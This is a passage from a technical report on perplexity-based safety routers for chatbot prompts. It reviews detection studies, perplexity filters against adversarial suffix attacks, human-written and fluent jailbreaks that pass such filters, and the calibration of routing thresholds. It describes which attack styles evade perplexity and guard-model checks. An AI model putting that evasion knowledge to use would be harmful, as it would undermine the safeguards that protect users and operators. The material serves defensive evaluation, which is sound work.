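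These figures come from the perplexity of the model's summaries, not of the articles it read, so they do not transfer directly to a router that scores prompts. A summary can be predictable for reasons largely unrelated to the article. Ren and colleagues noticed that the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", and a stock sentence like that probably has low perplexity.

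Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the summarisation test and found a similar AUROC of 0.417. For translation, both teams trained the same type of English–French translator on the same dataset and tried to detect text about information technology from the perplexity of the translation. Ren and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.343, and Hofmann and colleagues had 0.913. One translator had trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. This may or may not explain the gap, but a result from one reference model is a poor guide to how another will perform.

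Hofmann and colleagues also scored input text directly, which is closer to what a router would do. Their reference model, Pythia-160M, is a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They drew the unfamiliar texts from five sources. Four of the methods in the table use embeddings. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's average embedding lies from the centre of the training embeddings, adjusted for their spread. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to similar training texts. Deep SVDD learns to map familiar texts close to a central point. AP-OOD, the team's own method, learns how much weight to give each token instead of averaging them all.

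| Method | 4chan | Company reports | Long-COVID articles | Clinical records | Twitter | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.483 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.776 | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.353 | 0.547 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.979 | 0.678 | 76.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.653 | 89.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.556 | 0.641 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.811 | 0.693 | 89.9% |
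| AP-OOD | 0.880 | 0.681 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.867 | 55.8% |

Perplexity had the second-highest mean AUROC, behind AP-OOD and ahead of the three established embedding methods. On Twitter text, it had the highest AUROC.

Familiar text is the positive class in this experiment, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar text that a method misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar text. Perplexity missed 59.3% on average, ranging from 3% for Twitter to 87% for company reports, with 4chan at 73%. Even so, it had the lowest FPR95 of the five methods on both 4chan and company reports. AP-OOD had a much higher AUROC on 4chan but missed 88% of it at this threshold. An operator who could tolerate few false alarms might therefore prefer perplexity for 4chan.

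The pattern is consistent with the entropy identity. Company reports are formulaic, so a broad language model can probably predict them well even if it has seen few of them. Tweets are probably harder to predict because they are full of abbreviations, names and links. This is an inference, because Hofmann and colleagues did not measure the entropy of each source. Identifying a text's source also does not directly show which safety behaviour it needs. An anonymous forum such as 4chan contains both abuse and harmless chat, and a perfect detector of 4chan text would not distinguish them.

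### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A likelihood ratio can remove much of the effect of general predictability. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use an ordinary pretrained model as the background:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The fine-tuned model is the base model after further training on familiar text. That training should raise the likelihood of similar texts and so lower their S. A high S marks a text as unfamiliar. Many teams that have adapted an open model already have both versions, and computing S takes one pass through each.

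Earlier researchers found that this ratio worked less well than another method with GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked much better with larger models. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant | Requests with new intents | 0.821 | 0.917 |
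| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 in the top row understates how well likelihood can perform. Zhang and colleagues used the total likelihood of each text, and the newsgroup posts were far longer than the film reviews. Averaging per token, as perplexity does, would have removed much of the effect of length.

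The assistant requests resemble a router's prompts more closely, since they are short and the unfamiliar ones differ mainly in what the user wants. The ratio did better than likelihood on these requests, but an older method that used the intent labels of the familiar requests reached 0.982. On text messages, the ratio did worse than likelihood alone. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and both models give misspellings a low likelihood, so dividing one likelihood by the other cancels a useful clue.

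Short questions caused a more serious problem when Zhang and colleagues used models specialised in mathematics and law to try to detect questions from other fields. In four of the six comparisons they highlight, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC below 0.5. The lowest was 0.130, for a mathematics model given general yes-or-no questions. They attribute this to the questions being short and uninformative. But a lack of information should push the AUROC towards 0.5, so something must also have reversed the ranking.

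Their solution is to have the fine-tuned model answer the question and then compute the ratio on the answer. This raised the AUROC above 0.5 in all six comparisons, to between 0.614 and 0.992. The method would suit a safety router less well, because the router would have to wait for a trial answer, and for a dangerous request the system would have to start writing the answer it might need to withhold.

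A router based on this ratio would also need token probabilities from both models, which a proprietary service may not provide. The fine-tuning data would have to represent ordinary traffic in every language and format, and the operator would have to update it as usage changed. The data would also have to exclude the kinds of request that the router should catch, because fine-tuning on requests for malware, for example, would make similar requests look familiar. Even if the operator met all these requirements, the ratio would measure only how novel a prompt was, which doesn't determine the behaviour it needs.

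One of the spam experiments comes closer to choosing a behaviour, because it uses the behaviour-model design with two labels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on ordinary messages and another on spam, then compared the two likelihoods. This method reached AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on the two spam datasets above and SpamAssassin. However, with the same labels, logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, reached 0.985 to 0.994, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.997 to 1.000. Most of the improvement on text messages therefore seems to have come from the labelled spam, not from likelihood.

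### A proof about long sequences

Averaging can also hide a decisive error. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a copying task, in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must then reproduce the string. They assume a decoder-only Transformer, the design of most current language models, with position embeddings that meet a mathematical condition called compactness, as most common ones do. They also assume that the model always outputs the more probable bit and never gives a bit a probability of zero. The argument has four steps:

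1. Suppose the model copies some string correctly and confidently, however long the string grows.
2. Flip one bit. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that if two inputs have the same length and last symbol, and differ in a small enough share of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are nearly equal.
3. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough share. The model therefore still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
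4. The wrong bit adds a large but limited penalty to the log-perplexity, which is an average over all N bits. Dividing the penalty by N makes it vanish as the string grows.

Suppose the model gives each unchanged bit a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit 0.001. For a string of 1,000 bits, the perplexity is about 1.008 for the copy with the flipped bit and 1.001 for a correct copy. At 10,000 bits, the figures are about 1.0017 and 1.0010.

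Veličković and colleagues checked the result on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, and on a small Transformer trained to copy. They used strings of zeros and the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the perplexities of the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of reproducing the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

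The proof applies only indirectly to routing, because it concerns the perplexity of answers that can be right or wrong, while a router scores prompts, which have no correct version to compare them with. The proof therefore does not show that prompts needing different behaviours must have similar perplexities.

The division by N does carry over. If the handling of a 1,000-token prompt depends on one word, that word's own surprisal has a weight of only one thousandth in the average. The theorem in step 2 might also matter for a router that uses a model's verdict, because changing one word in a long enough prompt might barely change the verdict. But the proof does not establish how long the prompt would have to be for any particular model.

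### Prompts that differ by a word or two

Two prompts can share nearly all their words and still need different behaviours. *XSTest* (2023), a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones written by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person" turns a request the model should answer into one it should refuse.

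A left-to-right language model gives identical probabilities to the words two prompts share before they diverge, so the prompts' total log-likelihoods can differ only because of the changed words and the words that follow. In the table, where all figures are illustrative, the opening "How can I kill a" contributes 20 bits to each of the first two prompts.

| Prompt | Behaviour needed | Tokens | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity |
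|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | Normal answer | 8 | 29 | 3.6 | 12 |
| "How can I kill a person?" | Refusal | 7 | 26 | 3.7 | 13 |
| "What is the capital of France?" | Normal answer | 7 | 14 | 2.0 | 4 |
| "Does wulfenite scratch fluorite?" | Normal answer | 11 | 77 | 7.0 | 128 |

A perplexity threshold between 12 and 13 would separate the two "kill" prompts, but it would also flag the harmless question about minerals. The order of the two "kill" prompts is also unreliable, because the harmless one could easily have had the higher perplexity if it had asked about a program with a rarer name than Python.

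Harmless texts vary widely in perplexity. Wang and colleagues found that most short Wikipedia texts had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, a range of 3.3 bits per token. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, URLs and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. By contrast, changing one word in a 20-token prompt raises the average by only 0.2 bits per token if the new word has 4 bits more surprisal and the words after it remain equally predictable.

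Even a perfectly consistent difference of that size would be of little use to a router. Suppose the harmful version of every prompt scored exactly 0.2 bits per token higher than the harmless version. Comparing the two scores would always identify the harmful version, but a router receives only one version and has to compare its score with those of unrelated prompts. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 bit per token, the AUROC is only about 0.56.

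Linguists face a similar problem when they use probability to study grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. "He went to the store" should be more likely than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical. The paper therefore predicts that probability will reflect grammaticality in well-matched pairs of sentences but will not separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when they are unmatched.

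There is also evidence that perplexity can stay the same when a small edit reverses the meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered simple true and false statements in several ways and measured the average perplexity of each altered set. Negating the statements reversed their truth values but left average perplexity unchanged. Of the edits that kept the meaning, typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order raised average perplexity, while translation into French and Spanish did not measurably raise it.

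Haller and colleagues then compared perplexity with the published training data of the model OLMo. Across the altered sets, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in that data. Perplexity therefore partly measures how common a text's phrases are, and both harmful and harmless requests can contain common or rare phrases.

None of these experiments compared the perplexities of prompts that need different safety behaviours. The claim that minimal pairs will often have similar scores is therefore an inference from the arithmetic of averaging, the near-chance result for edited film reviews and the unchanged perplexity of negated statements. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against fluent attacks, is consistent with this claim, reporting that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 test records. Some harmful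 requests will still have high perplexity, for example because they name rare chemicals, but so will many chemistry students' questions.

The changed word can still provide strong evidence if the router compares suitable models. In the table, "person" has a surprisal of 5 bits, so the general model gives it a probability of 1/32 after "How can I kill a". If a model trained on harmful requests gave it a probability of 1/2, that word would multiply the prompt's likelihood under that model, relative to the general model, by 16. Because the router compares total log-likelihoods, the rest of the prompt would not dilute this evidence.

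## Using perplexity to catch machine-generated attack strings

Perplexity has worked best at detecting prompts that contain a string of gibberish. Some automated attacks add such a string to a harmful request because it makes the target model more likely to comply. Software finds the string by trial and error, and the basic version of this search does not favour readable text, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code.

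The earlier tokens in such a jumble barely help a reference model predict the next one. By the entropy identity, tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 average at least 15.6 bits each under any model, several times the usual figure for prose. Attack strings are far less predictable than anything most people type, though they are not completely random.

### Scoring the whole prompt

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) introduced the method in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They used published attack software to produce 1,407 prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack scored above 200. The low-scoring prompts still contained the software's placeholder, a repeated punctuation mark, and scored below 18 because even meaningless repetition is easy to predict.

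For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas scored nearly 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Most had low perplexity, but some scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were common among single words and short phrases, especially those with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", got no score because GPT-2 had no earlier text to predict them from. A router would need a separate rule for such messages.

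Prompt length helped to separate the two groups. An attack prompt contained a full request followed by a long string, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two numbers, the perplexity and the token count. They judged it by F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that are flagged) and gives recall more weight:

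F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Detector | F2, all test prompts | F2, human-written jailbreaks excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. Its F2 scores imply one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to ordinary text.

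That false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice. Many of the ordinary prompts came from question-answering and instruction datasets, which are tidier than real traffic, and Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to real use would be better. All the machine-generated attacks came from one program at its default settings, so the classifier may have learned the typical length of that program's output. The classifier also needed labelled attack strings for training, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of a likelihood score.

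Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain perplexity thresholds against the same kind of attack on five open models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, so all of those requests would pass without an attack string. With attack strings attached, at most 1% passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed a second filter that scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens.

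They then ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chat models.

| Reference model | Ordinary prompts flagged, whole-prompt filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

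Because of how Jain and colleagues set the threshold, the first column also shows that, on average, about 6% of ordinary instructions had a higher perplexity than the least predictable of the openly harmful requests. The filter detected the attack strings very well but, by design, could not detect the harm in the requests themselves. With Guanaco as the reference model, the windowed filter flagged more than six times as many ordinary prompts as it did with ChatGLM.

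### Why a window finds what an average hides

Averaging can hide an attack string in a long prompt, just as it can hide a short request. Suppose someone pastes a 180-token document that averages 4 bits per token, followed by a 20-token attack string that averages 12 bits per token. The total is 720 + 240 = 960 bits, or 4.8 bits per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 28. Without the string the perplexity would be 16, and both values are unremarkable.

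A windowed filter uses the same token probabilities but combines them differently:

1. It computes the surprisal of every token in one pass, as before.
2. It divides the prompt into consecutive windows of, say, ten tokens.
3. It averages the surprisals within each window.
4. It takes the highest of these averages as the prompt's score.
5. It compares that score with a threshold set on window scores from other prompts.

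In the example, 18 windows average about 4 bits and the last two average 12, so the score is 12 bits, a perplexity of 4,096. An odd passage raises the whole-prompt average by its extra surprisal multiplied by its share of the tokens, here 8 × 20/200 = 0.8 bits. If the passage fills a window, it raises that window's average by the full 8 bits.

This arithmetic may explain why the whole-prompt filter did so well in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Their attack strings were 20 tokens long and followed short requests. If the same string follows a 20-token request, the whole prompt averages 8 bits per token, a perplexity of 256, so the filter hardly needs a window. Windows should matter more on services whose users paste in long documents.

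Checking a prompt window by window also creates more chances for false alarms as the prompt gets longer. If an ordinary window has a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and windows are independent, the filter flags about 10% of 200-token prompts and 63% of 2,000-token prompts. A single web address or serial number in a long document may be enough to trigger it. An operator could prevent this by raising the threshold for longer prompts, but the filter would then miss milder anomalies in them.

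The best window length depends on the attack and the reference model. A window much longer than the string dilutes it with ordinary text, as the whole-prompt average does, while a very short window scores high on any rare word. The window's position also matters, because a ten-token string split evenly between two windows would average only 8 bits in each. Overlapping windows avoid that problem but add still more chances of a false alarm. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates individual tokens in the context of their neighbours instead of using fixed windows.

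In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) give the clearest comparison of windows with whole-prompt averages. They compared 1,012 prompts from five kinds of automated attack, some designed to produce readable strings, with 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexities. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91 on the same prompts, so the individual token probabilities still contained information that averaging had removed. The best window length was one token for two models, ten for three and fifteen for one. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse.

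Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the window with a running total, a standard method for detecting when a stream of measurements changes:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + z(t))

Here z(t) is how far the model's uncertainty at token t lies above its typical level, estimated from the operator's fixed instructions. The running total grows while uncertainty stays high and falls towards zero when uncertainty drops. Suppose a rare name has a z of 6 and each of 20 tokens in an attack string has a z of 1. A one-token window would rank the name higher, but the running total reaches 6 for the name and 20 for the string.

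This method had a higher F1 than the best window on all six models, although on one the difference was only 0.001. In most of their tests, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured uncertainty by entropy, which describes the model's prediction before the next token is known. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of ordinary surprisal did better, with an AUROC of 0.918 against 0.878 for entropy. The improvement over windows therefore came mainly from how the method combined evidence across tokens, and likelihood still worked well as the measure being combined.

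### Human-written jailbreaks pass

In the August 2026 audit *Breaking the Assumptions*, a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records. The audit used semantic jailbreaks, which rely on framing such as role-play instead of strange strings. It ran 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and tested the detector at five thresholds. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of the records.

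The 3,000 comparisons make the evidence look larger than it is, because they come from only 100 prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lowest threshold also scores below the other four, so those four comparisons add nothing. With zero detections among 100 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would still extend to about 3.7%. The audit's success rates also imply that just two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, account for 315 of the 346 successes.

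The detector also differed from the one Alon and Kamfonas proposed. The audit describes a "token-ratio detector" with thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 and a sliding window of ten tokens, but does not define the ratio. The thresholds cannot be raw perplexities, because much ordinary text scores above 10. The audit reports that 803 records "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without any signal above the threshold. It is unclear how this fits with a detector that never fired.

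The audit did not run the detector on machine-generated attack strings as a control, so a faulty detector that never flagged anything would have given the same result. It also did not score ordinary prompts, so it had no measured benign range to support its statement that the jailbreaks scored at or below that range. The audit's definition also partly determined the outcome, because it counts a jailbreak as semantic only if its perplexity is like that of ordinary text.

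Even so, the main conclusion is believable. The prompts were already public and nobody had tailored them to the defence, so getting past the filter took no special effort. Alon and Kamfonas had reported the same weakness three years earlier. The audit describes the result as a failure of deployment more than of design.

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing control by testing a perplexity filter against six attacks on the model Vicuna, including one that adds unreadable strings. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked a standard refusal phrase.

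| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (unreadable strings) | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (automated, readable) | 88% | 88% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 88% | 88% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 100% | 100% |
| SAP30 (model-written prompts) | 83% | 83% |
| Template (reusable jailbreak templates) | 40% | 40% |

The filter stopped every attack with an unreadable string and did not change the success rate of the other five. This is much better evidence than the audit's zero, because the same detector worked on the input it was designed for. The table also shows that perplexity detects unreadable text rather than machine-generated text in general, since software wrote several of the attacks that passed.

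A third experiment, from *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), grouped 28 hand-written attacks by how they work and measured perplexity's AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold. For attacks that set the model's instructions against its safety training, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.53 across six models, close to guessing. For attacks that put the request in a form the safety training may not have covered, it was about 0.68. Some hand-written jailbreaks therefore look slightly unusual, but not enough for perplexity to filter them reliably.

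Most surprisingly, prompts written in cipher nearly always had lower perplexity than ordinary prompts (AUROC below 0.03 on every model), although they might be expected to look like gibberish. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their fixed format and worked examples. Flagging low perplexity would have caught nearly all of them, but an operator would need to know in advance that cipher prompts score low, and that rule alone would miss gibberish. Flagging both very low and very high perplexity might catch both, but with more false alarms on formulaic but harmless prompts.

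Chen and colleagues also found that perplexity ranked AutoDAN's readable prompts above ordinary ones fairly often, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82. In Xu and colleagues' test, however, the filter did not reduce AutoDAN's success on Vicuna. The two experiments used different prompts and settings, but a plausible explanation for both results is that a threshold high enough to let most ordinary prompts through will also miss attacks that are only moderately unpredictable.

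### How a router should read the filter

A perplexity filter is useful as a narrow first check for unreadable text. It fires when the reference model assigns a very low probability to some passage. That passage could be an attack string, but it could also be an encryption key, a damaged file or a sentence in a language that was rare in the model's training data. Refusal would be a poor response to most of these. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one ordinary query in ten, and suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences.

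The location of the alarm can help with that next step. In the attacks that Alon and Kamfonas studied, the harmful request was in plain English beside the string. A router could therefore send only the readable part to a trained classifier and use the result to choose between a refusal and a normal answer. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and it would depend on the filter locating the string accurately. On Llama 2 7B, the alarms were only inside the attack string for between 17% and 46% of the prompts that windowed filters flagged, and for 80% of those that Alshaalan and Rodrigues's running total flagged.

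If the filter does not flag a prompt, that is evidence against an unreadable attack string but almost no evidence against other dangers. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier let through about 1% of machine-generated attacks and practically all ordinary prompts. When it lets a prompt through, the odds that the prompt contains such a string, rather than being ordinary, therefore fall by a factor of about 90. But the classifier also let through every human-written jailbreak in the test, so the odds of those do not change. It would probably also let through a plain request for ransomware or a message from someone in crisis.

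Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their detector as a gate in front of the guard model Llama Guard. Prompts that did not trigger the detector skipped the guard and were counted as safe. On 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, the gate cut calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42%. F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.81 when every prompt went through Llama Guard.

However, every attack in that test contained an optimised string. The test had no plain harmful requests or human-written jailbreaks, which are the prompts that would skip the guard because the detector did not flag them. The gate also could not catch attacks that the guard missed, because a prompt counted as unsafe only if both systems flagged it. Llama Guard on its own missed 15% of the attacks, and some of the strings had been optimised to fool it. Running the guard on every prompt and treating a perplexity alarm as a separate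 reason for closer inspection might catch some of the missed attacks, but it would save no guard calls.

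## Setting thresholds and measuring routing errors

To set a router's thresholds well, an operator needs to know which prompts fall on each side of them and how much harm each kind of mistake does. That requires labelled traffic, even with a likelihood score. Without labels, an operator can control how many prompts the router flags but can't check whether it flags the right ones.

### Labelling traffic by the behaviour it needs

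The first step is to sample real prompts and have reviewers record which safety behaviour each one needed. Reviewers should see the operator's instructions and the earlier messages, but not the router's score, which could influence their labels.

A random sample may contain too few prompts that need a rare safety behaviour. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a random sample of 20,000 will contain about ten. An operator therefore needs two samples. The operator can use a random sample to estimate the false-alarm rate and the share of traffic that needs each behaviour. Staff can build the second sample from user reports, keyword searches and existing classifiers, so that it has enough rare cases to measure what share of them the router misses. This sample will contain mostly cases that those methods can find, so the router will probably miss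 a larger share in practice.

The labels will also contain errors. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable. Even a tiny error rate matters for rare behaviours. If reviewers mislabel 0.1% of ordinary prompts as crises, a million prompts will yield about 1,000 false crisis labels and at most 500 true ones. A second reviewer should check every rare label, and some prompts should be labelled with more than one acceptable behaviour.

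### Putting a cost on each confusion

The next step is to write down how bad each routing error would be. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues from decision theory that a classifier with n classes needs n² values, one for each combination of true class and decision. The classifier's score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the number of cases with that combination. Six behaviours give 36 values, and setting the six for correct routing to zero leaves 30 to choose. The table shows hypothetical values for four behaviours.

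| Behaviour needed | Normal answer given | Stricter model used | Crisis support given | Refusal given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Stricter model | 50 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Crisis support | 100 | 60 | 0 | 200 |
| Refusal | 100 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

A chemistry student whose harmless question goes to a stricter model gets a slightly worse answer, which has a harm score of 1. A person in crisis who gets a refusal may stop looking for help, which has a harm score of 200. A router that makes ten mistakes of the first kind has the same accuracy as one that makes ten of the second, but their total harm scores are 10 and 2,000.

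People will disagree about these numbers. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a crisis is the wrong time for a chatbot to refuse emotional support, and that a cold referral to a hotline can also harm. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), many users described generic referrals as dismissive or inaccessible. Mental health professionals in the same study acknowledged that a referral can feel like abandonment but thought the risks of crisis support from a language model outweighed this. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking domain experts for plausible bounds on cost ratios instead of letting a model's scores determine them. An operator can then check whether the best threshold changes within those bounds.

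With a probability for each behaviour k, the router should choose the action a with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a = Σ p(k | prompt) × cost(k, a)

Suppose a message has a probability of 0.85 of needing a normal answer, 0.05 of needing the stricter model and 0.10 of needing crisis support. The expected loss is 12.5 for a normal answer, 6.85 for the stricter model, 3.55 for crisis support and 24.5 for a refusal. The router should offer crisis support because it has the lowest expected loss, even though the message probably doesn't need it.

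The operator has to estimate these probabilities, because a perplexity score does not supply them. One way is to divide labelled traffic into bands of perplexity, count how often each behaviour is needed in each band, and assign each band the action with the lowest expected loss. If the proportions barely change from band to band, the router will usually choose the same action for every prompt.

Developers can assign a weight to each kind of error, as Google DeepMind did for its detector of cyberattack requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, not to individual prompts, a missed attack can still count for more than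 a false alarm. If 500 prompts in a million were attacks and the rest were ordinary traffic, one percentage point of misses would be 5 prompts, and one percentage point of false alarms would be 9,995. Each missed attack would then count about 200 times as much as each false alarm on ordinary traffic.

### Choosing thresholds on one set and testing on another

Once the labels and costs are ready, calibration has four steps:

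1. Divide the labelled prompts into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all prompts from one user or one template in the same set.
2. Choose the thresholds that give the lowest total cost on the calibration set, after weighting the prompts to match real traffic.
3. Freeze the thresholds.
4. Route the test set, and report the full table of confusions and its total cost.

In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) explain that results are optimistic when measured on the data used to make design decisions. They also warn against splitting related samples between sets. For example, a threshold chosen on one copy of a popular prompt template and tested on another would look more reliable than it is.

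The calibration set also has to resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One of its detectors was windowed perplexity, tested with four reference models on twelve jailbreak families.

| Reference model | Real-user prompts flagged, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, 5% threshold from real users | Attacks caught, 1% threshold from real users |
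|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| Mistral | 13.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna | 17.4% | 22.6% | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The curated threshold flagged about two and a half to three and a half times as many real prompts as intended. Each threshold was set using only 200 calibration prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely raise the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Recalibrating on real traffic corrected the false-alarm rate but reduced the average share of attacks caught to between 12% and 25%. Detection varied widely by type of attack. With three of the four reference models, perplexity caught every prompt in one family of suffix attacks even at the 1% threshold, but it did much worse on fluent attacks.

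Even two collections of real conversations can need different thresholds. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 prompts from one public collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another. The first collection was 46% English and the second 79%, but that may not be why the rates differed.

Changes in template and format can be worse. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity detector for AI agents, using a threshold that raised no alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies. On new request templates and source formats, the detector flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. Zero alerts in 192 independent replies would normally rule out a true false-alarm rate above about 1.5% only for replies of the same kind. The strict threshold also reduced correct detections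 for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

A threshold is hard to adjust when nearly all scores are close to zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its verdict probabilities were practically zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave its label directly had smoother probabilities, so its threshold was easier to adjust. Perplexity also avoids this problem because it varies continuously, but it can still rank prompts badly.

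### What happens when special cases are rare

Suppose 500 of 1,000,000 prompts need special handling. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces

- 0.95 × 500 = 475 correct flags
- 0.01 × 999,500 = 9,995 false alarms

The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 475 / 10,470, or about 4.5%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05%. To confirm a rate that low, an operator would need at least 6,000 ordinary test prompts, and more if the detector flagged any of them.

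Hofmann and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 59% for perplexity on text, meaning that the detector missed 59% of unfamiliar text when its threshold accepted 95% of ordinary text. A router with these error rates would flag 5% of ordinary prompts, about 50,000, and miss about 296 of the 500 special ones. Misreading the 59% as the share of ordinary prompts flagged would put the number misrouted at nearly 590,000.

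The table compares these cases assuming that all 500 people need crisis support. It uses the earlier hypothetical penalties of 100 for each missed crisis and 3 for each unnecessary offer of support.

| Router | Special prompts caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Precision | Total cost | Cost relative to no router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer for everyone | 0 | 0 | – | 50,000 | 1.0 |
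| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 32,485 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity, FPR95 read correctly | 204 | 49,975 | 0.4% | 179,525 | 3.6 |
| FPR95 misread as false alarms | 475 | 589,705 | 0.08% | 1,771,615 | 35 |

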